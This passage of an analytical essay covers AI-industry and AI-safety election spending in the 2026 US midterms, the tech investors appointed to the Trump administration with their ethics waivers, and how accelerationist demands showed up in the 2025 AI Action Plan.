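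Election spending soon far exceeded what the AI start-ups spent on lobbying. Andreessen and Horowitz have each given $25 million to a single super PAC network, slightly more than Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2024.

### Leading the Future

That network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million promised, less than two months after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. Its founders said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China lead in AI, and the politicians who support such policies. Fortune (2025) noted that its positions would mostly match those of Sacks, then the White House's AI czar. Its main goal is a single set of light federal rules that overrides state laws.

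Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in Molly White's tracker of technology money in elections, lists $80.8 million in contributions to the network's super PACs. About $75 million of this, more than nine-tenths, came from Andreessen, Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The network put the total for all its groups at more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). One of those groups, Build American AI, is a non-profit that does not have to name its donors.

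Brockman's role is awkward for the idea of Little Tech. In 2023 Andreessen had warned about a cartel of licensed companies, and OpenAI was an obvious candidate for it. Two years later he and Brockman, OpenAI's president, were paying for the same campaign. Both could reasonably want a single national rule, but by then the campaign represented AI investors and one very large AI company at least as much as start-ups.

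The organisers copied Fairshake and hired one of its strategists. Fairshake had spent heavily in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto, and claimed credit when he lost. The Argument describes Fairshake's method as a simple threat to run hostile advertisements against politicians who opposed crypto, in both the primary and the general election. Fairshake also gave money to friendly candidates in both parties. Leading the Future likewise funds friendly candidates in both parties, through one committee for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission.

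The AI industry's support for Democrats annoyed the White House. Trump's allies wanted the industry to spend its money solely on his agenda, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. Josh Vlasto, the strategist Leading the Future shared with Fairshake, had also once worked for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. Andreessen and Horowitz had endorsed Trump, but part of their money was now going to his opponents. Funding both parties makes sense for donors who want a law that will outlast one president, because such a law usually needs votes from both.

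In late March 2026 Trump's allies launched their own group, Innovation Council Action, run by Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff. *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* (Macias, 2026) describes Sacks as the group's champion and reports that it planned to spend more than $100 million on candidates who favour deregulation. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* reported no spending by the group in federal or state records. Non-profits can spend money on some kinds of political work without reporting it, so the group may still have been active.

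### Money from the safety side

AI-safety advocates built a rival network, Public First. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it a few months after Leading the Future was founded. It too has a committee for each party and a non-profit, Public First Action, that can keep its donors secret. In Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), published on 30 June, the non-profit said $20 million of the $80 million had arrived in the previous ten days.

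Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says the group may spend both gifts only on public education and policy work, not on electing anyone. But if Anthropic pays for the policy work, other donors' money is free for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC network, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

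Accelerationists say that Anthropic wants rules its smaller competitors could not afford to follow. Citation Needed's *Networks* mentions similar criticism and calls Anthropic the network's main funder. Anthropic may well be the largest funder, but by the end of June it had supplied only about a quarter of the $80 million that Public First Action claimed.

By late June, groups favouring regulation had spent more on elections than Leading the Future and its allies, nearly $28 million against $22 million, according to a count Rogelberg cites. Each side can plausibly say it was responding to the other. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not pushed for state AI laws. Anthropic's supporters could reply that Andreessen and Horowitz were spending tens of millions on elections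 before Anthropic gave Public First anything.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Much of this money went into one Manhattan primary. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which set safety rules for frontier AI developers in the state. When he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, Leading the Future made him its first target and spent about $8 million against him. Groups that favour regulation spent about $19 million to support him, most of it from Public First. Sledge attributes $21.3 million of the spending in this race to the two main networks, about 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries nationwide.

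The advertisements instead attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company whose customers include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. One included the line "Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE," according to NBC News. Bores says he left Palantir because he objected to its work for ICE. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, supports Leading the Future, so the campaign was criticising Bores for having worked at a company co-founded by one of its own supporters. Public First's Democratic committee replied with advertisements about right-wing billionaires trying to buy the seat.

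Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another Democratic assemblyman, who won 39% of the vote. AI money probably did not decide the result. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. The safety side, which backed Bores, also outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one.

Leading the Future gained little from Bores's defeat. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and in his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. He supports a moratorium on data centres, which Bores does not. According to an article reposted by Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 1047, Dean Ball thought it reasonable to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. Ball is a former Trump White House adviser who helped write its AI Action Plan. Leading the Future's election-night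 statement did not name Bores and praised "strong and smart guardrails", wording that would also suit Public First.

Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future wanted to show other politicians that anyone who regulates AI without consulting the industry will face an expensive campaign, while Public First wanted to show that it would protect them. On this view, the $8 million could have worked as a warning even if it did not change any votes in Manhattan. But legislators could also have noticed that the target received $19 million in help and that a supporter of AI regulation won anyway. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

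### The November 2026 midterms

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle. Leading the Future spent $37.3 million of that in 50 races. About half of its money supported Republicans, 28% supported Democrats and 22% opposed Bores.

Its record in the primaries looks excellent. As of July, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries, one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost, and two had not yet faced voters, according to a CNBC count reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's.

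A super PAC can produce such a record by mostly backing candidates who are likely to win anyway. Suppose it backs 45 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and five who each have a 50% chance. It can expect about 47 wins out of 50, or 93%, even if its advertisements have no effect. Fairshake's spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92% for 2026. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races, close to the nine expected from coin tosses.

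White's *Election results* found that AI and crypto super PACs got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%. But only 72% of their money went to the winning side, because they lost some of the races where they spent the most.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, largely in safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A watchdog quoted in his article thinks the companies had underestimated how much the public dislikes data centres. Another explanation is that the donors wanted safe seats, because a member of Congress who is certain to be re-elected will still vote on AI bills and may remember who helped.

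In the competitive races where AI groups spent money, their candidates did badly. The table shows the races whose results were known by the morning after the election. Most of the amounts come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
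| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas, Senate | AI groups: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
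| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Rutinel won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

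Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group. Guardrails Alliance and You Can Push Back both campaign for AI regulation.

Both of Leading the Future's candidates on this list lost, and so did one of Public First's. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and a few million dollars could not save Republicans in such a bad year. Because Republicans without any AI money also lost close races, and the wins came in safe seats, these results don't show whether AI money helps or hurts a candidate.

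Graham's race in South Carolina comes closest to a verdict on AI. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". On election day, voters across the country opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, notes that Graham was not an especially strong supporter of AI and thinks the industry was desperate to keep its allies. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

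The threat from Fairshake, whose method Leading the Future had copied, also weakened somewhat. Brown, the most famous candidate Fairshake had defeated, ran for the Senate again in Ohio and won, even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him.

### Advertisements that did not mention AI

Many of the advertisements that AI groups paid for were not about AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that at least seven congressional candidates in Texas had received more than $2.8 million from AI-linked super PACs, whose names and advertisements gave voters little idea where the money came from. One advertisement promoted Chris Gober, formerly the chief lawyer for Musk's super PAC, without mentioning AI. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto groups in the Illinois primaries mostly promised voters that their candidates would fight the Trump administration. Two of Leading the Future's main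 donors had endorsed Trump less than two years earlier.

Super PACs for other causes do the same. AI is unpopular, but few people vote on it, so a campaign that wants to win an election will talk about issues that matter more to voters. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57% of voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but it ranked only 29th among 39 issues in a survey of more than 6,000 people by the polling firm Blue Rose Research.

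The safety side has less excuse for obscuring its links to the AI industry. Carson says that voters are "firmly pro-safeguards", and if he is right, his candidates should gain by saying they support safeguards. Yet his network's committees have names like Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, and the Texas Tribune includes both among the groups that obscured their industry links.

The founders of e/acc wanted people to repeat their argument that governments should leave AI alone, but the investors who took up their cause spent millions on messages that left it out, such as advertisements about ICE. Those advertisements may change who wins a seat, but they cannot persuade anyone of the argument. A candidate who wins with that help therefore has no mandate from voters to deregulate AI, though the candidate may owe the donors a favour.

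## Who entered government and what they believe

The investors' circle gained influence through appointments well before it did through election spending. When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan had already been working on AI policy in the White House for about seven months. Others from the same circle also took federal posts. Among them, only Marc Andreessen is known to have used the e/acc label, and he holds a volunteer seat on an advisory council.

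### Recruitment after the election

After the November 2024 election, Trump's transition team interviewed candidates at offices in West Palm Beach, Florida. *The Silicon Valley billionaires steering Trump’s transition* (Schleifer, Haberman and Swan, New York Times, December 2024) reports that Andreessen worked there for at least a couple of weeks and interviewed people for senior jobs at the State Department, the Pentagon and the Department of Health and Human Services. Shaun Maguire, an investor at Sequoia Capital, interviewed candidates for defence jobs. Jared Birchall, who runs Elon Musk's family office, helped put together councils on AI and crypto policy.

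Some interviewers and organisers were also applying for jobs themselves. Michael Kratsios co-led the transition's technology policy group while seeking to run the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and he got the job. Scott Kupor, a managing director at Andreessen's firm, a16z, hoped to run the agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing. Trump instead chose him to run the Office of Personnel Management, which sets the rules for federal hiring.

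The investors had limited influence over appointments. Candidates typically faced at least three teams of interviewers, who scored them on competence and agreement with Trump's vision, among other qualities. They also had to meet prospective cabinet members and the president's personnel staff. This process favours people who already agree with Trump, whether or not they believe in effective accelerationism. Andreessen also had goals outside AI. Schleifer and colleagues report that he was pressing for looser crypto rules, a change of direction at the Federal Trade Commission and reform of defence contracting.

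Joe Lonsdale, the investor who had hosted Guillaume Verdon on his podcast, described the recruits' motives as public-spirited. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) that many of his friends planned to "work hard for free" and that most of them did not get along with the big technology companies. By May 2025, *How Silicon Valley's influence in Washington benefits the tech elite* (Bellan, 2025) had counted more than three dozen employees, allies and investors of Musk, Andreessen, Peter Thiel and the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey in federal agencies. Companies linked to the four men had collected about $6 billion in federal contracts. The count is based on business ties and does not show how many of these people believed in acceleration.

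### The posts and their powers

The table lists people with ties to technology investors, plus Dean Ball for contrast. A dash means that reports of the appointment don't quote the person on e/acc or AI risk.

| Name | Earlier tie | Post and dates | Powers | Own words on e/acc or AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder of a16z | Science council, from March 2026 | Advice only | Called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" in 2023 |
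| David Sacks | *All-In* host; partner at Craft Ventures | AI and crypto czar, January 2025 to March 2026; co-chair of the science council | Helped draft AI policy; now advises | "I think this is becoming a panic" (September 2026) |
| Sriram Krishnan | Former a16z partner; started many of the investors' group chats | Senior AI policy adviser, January 2025 to June 2026 | Helped draft AI policy | Credited Trump with keeping America ahead "in the AI race" |
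| David Friedberg | *All-In* host | Science council, from March 2026 | Advice only | – |
| Scott Kupor | Managing director at a16z | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, from July 2025; AI task force, October 2026 | Federal hiring rules | – |
| Michael Kratsios | Chief of staff at Thiel Capital | Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, from March 2025; co-chair of the science council | Coordinates technology policy across agencies | Told the United Nations in 2025 that America rejects centralised global control of AI |
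| Emil Michael | Former Uber executive | Pentagon's chief technology officer, from May 2025; AI task force, October 2026 | Military research and AI | Accused Anthropic's chief executive of wanting to control the military (February 2026) |
| JD Vance | Former venture capitalist who once worked for Thiel; close to Sacks | Vice president, from January 2025; AI task force, October 2026 | Elected office | Told a 2025 summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety |
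| Jim O'Neill | Former head of Thiel's foundation | Deputy health secretary, from June 2025 | Health policy | – |
| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI and SpaceX | Leader of the Department of Government Efficiency, January to May 2025 | Cuts to staff and spending | Signed the March 2023 letter asking for a pause |
| Dean Ball | Policy researcher | Adviser at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, April to August 2025 | Helped write the AI Action Plan | Called in 2024 for AI companies to disclose more about risks |

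Sacks's formal powers were modest. In January 2025 Trump signed an order on AI (reprinted by CustomsMobile) directing Sacks and the president's science and national security advisers to prepare an action plan and review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order. Sacks could recommend that an agency drop a rule but couldn't issue or repeal one, so his influence depended on how often Trump took his advice.

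Kupor's job lets him influence who works for the government, though it has little to do with AI rules. In December 2025 his office launched the US Tech Force, a programme to recruit about 1,000 technologists for federal agencies with the help of private companies.

### What the appointees believe

Andreessen, who used the label and joined the founders' discussions, is the clearest case. The New Atlantis also listed O'Neill among those who had taken an interest in the movement. That interest is weaker evidence, and O'Neill went to the health department, where he had little say over AI.

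Sacks, Krishnan, Friedberg and Kupor worked or socialised with people who used the effective accelerationist label, but none of them is known to have used it. Sacks mostly gives reasons that a China hawk with no interest in the movement could also give. In June 2026 he said America was only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose its lead by overregulating (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was turning into a panic (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

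Sacks has not consistently supported leaving markets alone, either. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, he was one of the loudest voices calling for the government to step in, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). The e/acc founders would find that hard to defend, given their faith in competition. One could reply that he wanted to protect depositors, many of them start-ups, from the bank's mistake.

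Krishnan's record is harder to classify. He helped design the national AI framework that accelerationists wanted, but such a framework is still a form of regulation. *White House AI Adviser Krishnan to Step Down* (ANI, 2026) reports that he listed the framework and the AI Action Plan among his achievements. He left while Trump was considering having the government buy stakes in AI companies, an idea few accelerationists would like. *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (South China Morning Post, 2026) notes that he gave no reason for leaving, so any link between the two is a guess.

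Kratsios came to the same policy earlier. He had been chief of staff at Thiel Capital before joining the first Trump administration as deputy chief technology officer, as Fortune (2024) recounts. At that time Thiel was the only prominent Trump supporter in Silicon Valley. In January 2020, when Kratsios was chief technology officer, the White House proposed principles telling agencies to avoid rules that would needlessly hold back AI, more than two years before Jezos announced e/acc. His views on regulation therefore cannot have come from the movement, although it may have helped them gain a larger following.

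Vance's rise and Michael's views on AI can also be explained without e/acc. Vance became vice president by winning an election, and Thiel had paid for much of his earlier Senate campaign. Michael's best-known remarks about AI come from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. He objected to a company setting limits on what the armed forces could do. That is an argument about who commands the military, and an accelerationist who distrusts central authority might well have sided with Anthropic.

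Ball, by contrast, opposed heavy regulation but took some of the risks seriously. He had argued against California's SB 1047, and a few weeks after it was vetoed in 2024, he co-wrote an article in Time with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks advanced AI could end in catastrophe. They asked the leading AI companies to be more open about what their models could do and how they kept them safe. The White House hired Ball six months later, so worrying about AI risk did not disqualify someone from working on the AI Action Plan. However, he was on staff for only about four months and had far less access to Trump than Sacks did.

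### Part-time office and ethics waivers

Many of the technology executives who helped with the transition did not want to give up their earnings. Schleifer and colleagues found that they were looking for part-time roles, since a full-time job might force them to sell their investments. The law allows this for "special government employees", who may work for the government for up to 130 days in any 365-day period. They can keep a private job and follow looser ethics rules than full-time staff. Congress intended the category to let the government borrow experts for short periods.

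Trump announced Sacks's appointment in December 2024. Fortune (2024) described Sacks as one of Trump's most prominent supporters and fundraisers in Silicon Valley. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, cited press reports in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025) that Trump's team had scaled the job back because Sacks did not want to leave Craft Ventures or go through Senate confirmation. Sacks confirmed on X that he wanted to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley.

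Working half of a five-day week comes to exactly 130 days a year, so the arrangement left no room for extra work. The ethics office counts any day on which a special employee does more than trivial tasks, wherever the person is. In September 2025 Senator Warren's office (2025) released a letter in which eight Democratic and independent members of Congress asked Sacks how many days he had worked. They calculated that he would have passed the 130-day limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day. Sacks said he was working part-time, so the calculation does not show that he broke the rule, but nobody outside the government could check because the number of days he had worked was not public.

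The bigger dispute was about Sacks's investments. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, unless the government grants a waiver. The White House granted Sacks a waiver for crypto on 5 March 2025. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes its main provision, which covered "particular matters of general applicability", meaning policies that affect the whole industry rather than one company. Trump had fired the head of the Office of Government Ethics a month earlier.

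Before the waiver, Sacks and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, of which at least $85 million belonged to Sacks personally. Warren's letter says that his remaining stakes in private crypto-related companies made up less than 3.8% of his investments. The White House reasoned that this was too small a share to affect his integrity. For someone with $1 billion in investments, however, 3.8% would still be $38 million.

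Sacks later received a second waiver, for AI. *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role* says the White House declared in the two waivers that he would sell most of his crypto and AI assets. Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon given in advance.

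### The New York Times investigation and Sacks's reply

At the end of November 2025, The New York Times reported that Sacks had 708 technology investments, mostly through Craft Ventures, and that 449 of them (63%) were in companies with ties to AI. Fortune (2025) quotes the newspaper's conclusion that Sacks "has positioned himself to personally benefit" from his role. The Times also found that he had given technology executives access to the White House and had supported policies that could let chipmakers such as Nvidia sell up to $200 billion more abroad.

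The investigation did not establish that Sacks had made money from his government work. The reporters acknowledged that this was hard to tell, because his ethics filings left out the value of his remaining AI and crypto stakes and the dates he sold the others. The number of stakes is also a poor guide to how much he could gain. A venture capital firm typically holds small stakes in many young companies. Most of these stakes will never be worth much, but a single successful one can be worth more than all the rest.

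Sacks denied any wrongdoing. On *All-In*, he said he had sold "hundreds of millions of dollars" in promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. Michigan Public confirms that he had sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and Musk's xAI. TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’* summarises a four-page letter from his lawyers, who made several other points:

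- Congress created special government employees precisely so that people from business could advise the government.
- The reporters had dropped one allegation after another, including an account of a dinner with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that never took place.
- Sacks had given up any podcast revenue tied to AI or crypto companies.
- The paper had played down similar conflicts among Democrats who held the same status, such as Anita Dunn, an adviser to Biden.

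Some of this is persuasive. Selling shares in fast-growing AI companies in early 2025 probably cost Sacks money, and critics who object to the status itself should object to it under both parties. But he could have lost money on the investments he sold and still stood to gain from the ones he kept. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. That is hard to reconcile with the crypto waiver, in which the White House acknowledged that he could affect the value of his own holdings and said that the final decision was its own. Sacks could settle much of the argument by publishing the values and sale dates of his investments.

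Even a full account of Sacks's finances would not show why he opposes regulation. His 449 AI stakes give him a reason to want few rules, but he may have invested in AI because he sincerely thinks few rules are best. Steve Bannon, who had been lobbying at Trump's Florida club against Sacks's policies, told NPR that the conflicts of interest bothered him less than Sacks's judgement.

### The science council

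Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in January 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a council of up to 24 members, with the AI czar as one of its two co-chairs. It had no members besides its co-chairs until 25 March 2026, when *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) named 13. Sacks and Kratsios are the co-chairs.

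Andreessen and Friedberg come from the investors' circle. Several others run or helped build some of the world's largest technology companies: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, Michael Dell of Dell, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD. Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run nuclear energy companies, Fred Ehrsam co-founded the crypto exchange Coinbase, and John Martinis is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

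Martinis is the only university scientist among the 13 members. In Trump's first term, eight of the council's 15 members were university scientists and only two were chief executives, according to Taylor (2026), *White House Announces PCAST Members*. When earlier presidents wanted people from industry, they usually chose heads of research. None of the 13 is known mainly for work on AI safety, although the White House said it would add more members.

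The council's membership weakens the argument that technology investors went to Washington on behalf of start-ups. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had campaigned for "Little Tech", and Lonsdale had said that his friends mostly did not get along with the technology giants. Fifteen months later, Andreessen was sitting on a council with the giants' founders and chief executives. These members share an interest in building AI quickly because they sell the models, chips, computing services or electricity that it needs. That interest gives most of them enough reason to favour acceleration, regardless of e/acc.

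The council can only make recommendations. A seat brings prestige and some contact with officials, but Huang and Zuckerberg could reach the president without one.

### Influence after leaving

Sacks and the White House gave conflicting accounts of whether he was still czar. When the White House announced the tech advisory council's members, a senior White House adviser told Fox Business that Sacks would keep his duties as czar (*Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*). The next day, according to Reuters, Sacks told Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee had run out. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) then reported that an administration official had confirmed he was no longer czar and said his 130 days had not been consecutive. If he spread 130 days evenly over the fourteen months since the inauguration, he worked about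 two days a week.

Sacks kept his influence after giving up the title. Basu calls him "a powerful outside adviser with direct access to the president". The best evidence came about two months after he left, when he objected to reviews of frontier models and Trump backed away from them. Six months after he left, a CBS News headline still called him a top Trump adviser on AI. The 130-day limit no longer applies, so he can advise Trump as often as Trump is willing to listen.

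Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, reports that Krishnan plans to start an outside institution devoted to AI policy. People often move between government and policy organisations in Washington, under both parties. They bring useful experience, and their former colleagues tend to take their calls.

### Officials from outside the circle

In September 2026 Trump promised to create an "AI Force" and said he would not allow AI development to slow down, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead what he now called the Super Intelligence Force, rather than Chamath Palihapitiya, an *All-In* host and member of the investors' circle.

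Clayton is a lawyer and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). In December 2020, shortly before he left, the commission sued the cryptocurrency company Ripple. Crypto investors complained bitterly about such lawsuits under Biden, so Clayton would not be an obvious choice for a president who took orders from them.

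Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Kupor, Michael and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Ferguson is a conservative lawyer whose agency opened an inquiry in 2025 into how AI chatbots affect children. Of these six, only Kupor came from a16z, though Michael and Vance had also worked in technology or venture capital. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so its members have to rely on the powers of their own offices. Clayton, Ferguson and Bessent have considerable powers of this kind, which Sacks never had.

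The White House's claim that Trump listens to a variety of experts has some support. Bannon could lobby against Sacks's policies at the president's club, and Trump set aside Sacks's idea of challenging state AI laws the first few times Sacks raised it, though he signed an order to do so in December 2025. The science council is much less varied. The administration chose its members, and nearly all of them have run technology companies.

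## How the ideas reached policy texts

David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan and their colleagues could draft policy and give advice but rarely made the decisions, so their influence should be easiest to see in policy documents. The accelerationists' four main demands, on licences, open weights, liability and state laws, all appear in some form in documents the Trump administration published between January 2025 and March 2026. That does not prove accelerationists put them there, because other people wanted the same things, and some officials had for years.

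### The January 2025 order and Vance's speech in Paris

Hours after taking office on 20 January 2025, Trump revoked dozens of Biden's executive orders, including the one on AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The order's stated purpose was to sustain America's dominance in AI in order to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security".

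The investors probably did not give Trump the idea of revoking Biden's order. He promised to cancel it in December 2023, at a rally in Iowa, seven months before Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed him. Republicans repeated the promise in their July 2024 platform and wrote that AI development should be rooted in free speech and human flourishing, a phrase that reappeared in the new order. Trump also used the order to call for AI systems free from ideological bias, which reflected years of Republican complaints about social media companies and had little to do with effective accelerationism.

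Vice President JD Vance came closer to the investors' case on 11 February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. He said excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned that when large companies ask for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would protect the public or the companies. Andreessen had made the same argument about self-interested "Bootleggers" in June 2023, but Vance, a former venture capitalist, could have picked it up from almost anyone in the business, and he had already used it at a Senate hearing in July 2024.

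In the rest of the speech, Vance moved away from e/acc. He wanted American AI to be free from ideological bias, and he promised that AI would make workers more productive rather than replace them. Guillaume Verdon and Bayeslord would not have made that promise, since they welcome the prospect of nonhuman minds.

### What companies and campaigners asked for

In February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what the action plan should contain. The official archive, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, holds 10,068 responses. Four of them cover most of the range of opinion among people who work on advanced AI.

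Andreessen's firm, a16z, wanted the federal government to lead in regulating AI models and the states to police only harmful conduct. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, compare AI with computers, saying that no law dictates how to build a computer but the law does forbid using one to hurt people. They also asked for a National AI Competitiveness Institute to give start-ups and researchers computing power, data and testing tools. Andreessen had written in 2023 that the government should neither obstruct nor assist start-ups, so his firm had apparently become more open to government assistance.

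OpenAI (2025) proposed that AI companies voluntarily let the federal government test their models and tell it about new risks. In return, the companies would get protection from state laws on the security of frontier models, such as California's vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override them.

Anthropic (2025) focused on national security. The company expected AI systems to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, a small testing body that Biden's administration had set up, and to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. It also wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027.

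The fourth comment came from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The group asked for federal testing of AI models, stronger security at AI laboratories and checks on people who order synthetic DNA, which a terrorist could use to build a virus. Its president, Brad Carson, later co-founded the Public First network.

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces its recommendations, so readers can check what happened to nine of the requests.

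| Request | Who made it | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Override or limit state AI laws | a16z, OpenAI | Partly: agencies should consider a state's AI rules when they award some grants |
| Regulate harmful uses, not model development | a16z | Mostly: no new legal duties for developers, but no promise to rule them out |
| Support open models | a16z, OpenAI | Yes |
| Protect training on copyrighted works | a16z, OpenAI | No |
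| Test frontier models for security risks | OpenAI, Anthropic, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Yes, in partnership with developers |
| Tighten controls on chip exports | Anthropic, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Partly: better enforcement, and new controls on components of chipmaking machines |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Yes, for institutions with federal research money |
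| Make AI companies with federal contracts prove they have safeguards against weapons of mass destruction | Americans for Responsible Innovation | No |
| Speed up permits and power for data centres | OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes, including the use of federal land |

By this count, Americans for Responsible Innovation did about as well as a16z. Each made four of the nine requests and got most of what it wanted on two or three of them. But the requests were not equally important. Above all, a16z wanted the government to leave model developers alone, and the plan does that. The safety requests that succeeded required little of developers, because they involved research, voluntary testing or rules for others, such as laboratories that buy DNA. The request that would have bound developers failed.

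Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted the government to use its contracts to make AI companies show that their models could not help build weapons of mass destruction. The plan instead uses contracts to make developers keep their models free from "top-down ideological bias".

In a few places the plan closely resembles a particular comment. Anthropic suggested that laboratories and intelligence agencies share information about threats, as Information Sharing and Analysis Centers already do for power companies and banks. The plan proposes an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, though for critical infrastructure rather than AI laboratories. Anthropic also wanted nearly every federal worker to have an AI assistant, and the plan would give access to frontier language models to all employees whose work could benefit. OpenAI had suggested checking foreign models for back doors and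 "malign influence", and the plan includes a similar check. None of these ideas was unusual enough to prove copying.

Two safety-minded organisations quickly claimed some credit for the White House's AI Action Plan. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* says many of the recommendations reflect the company's own comment, but still asks for strict export controls and transparency rules. MacKenzie, in *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, lists seven proposals that Americans for Responsible Innovation had shared with the administration, including research on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers). These statements are weak evidence of influence, because an organisation that wants to stay on good terms with the White House has good reason to praise the plan and take some credit for it.

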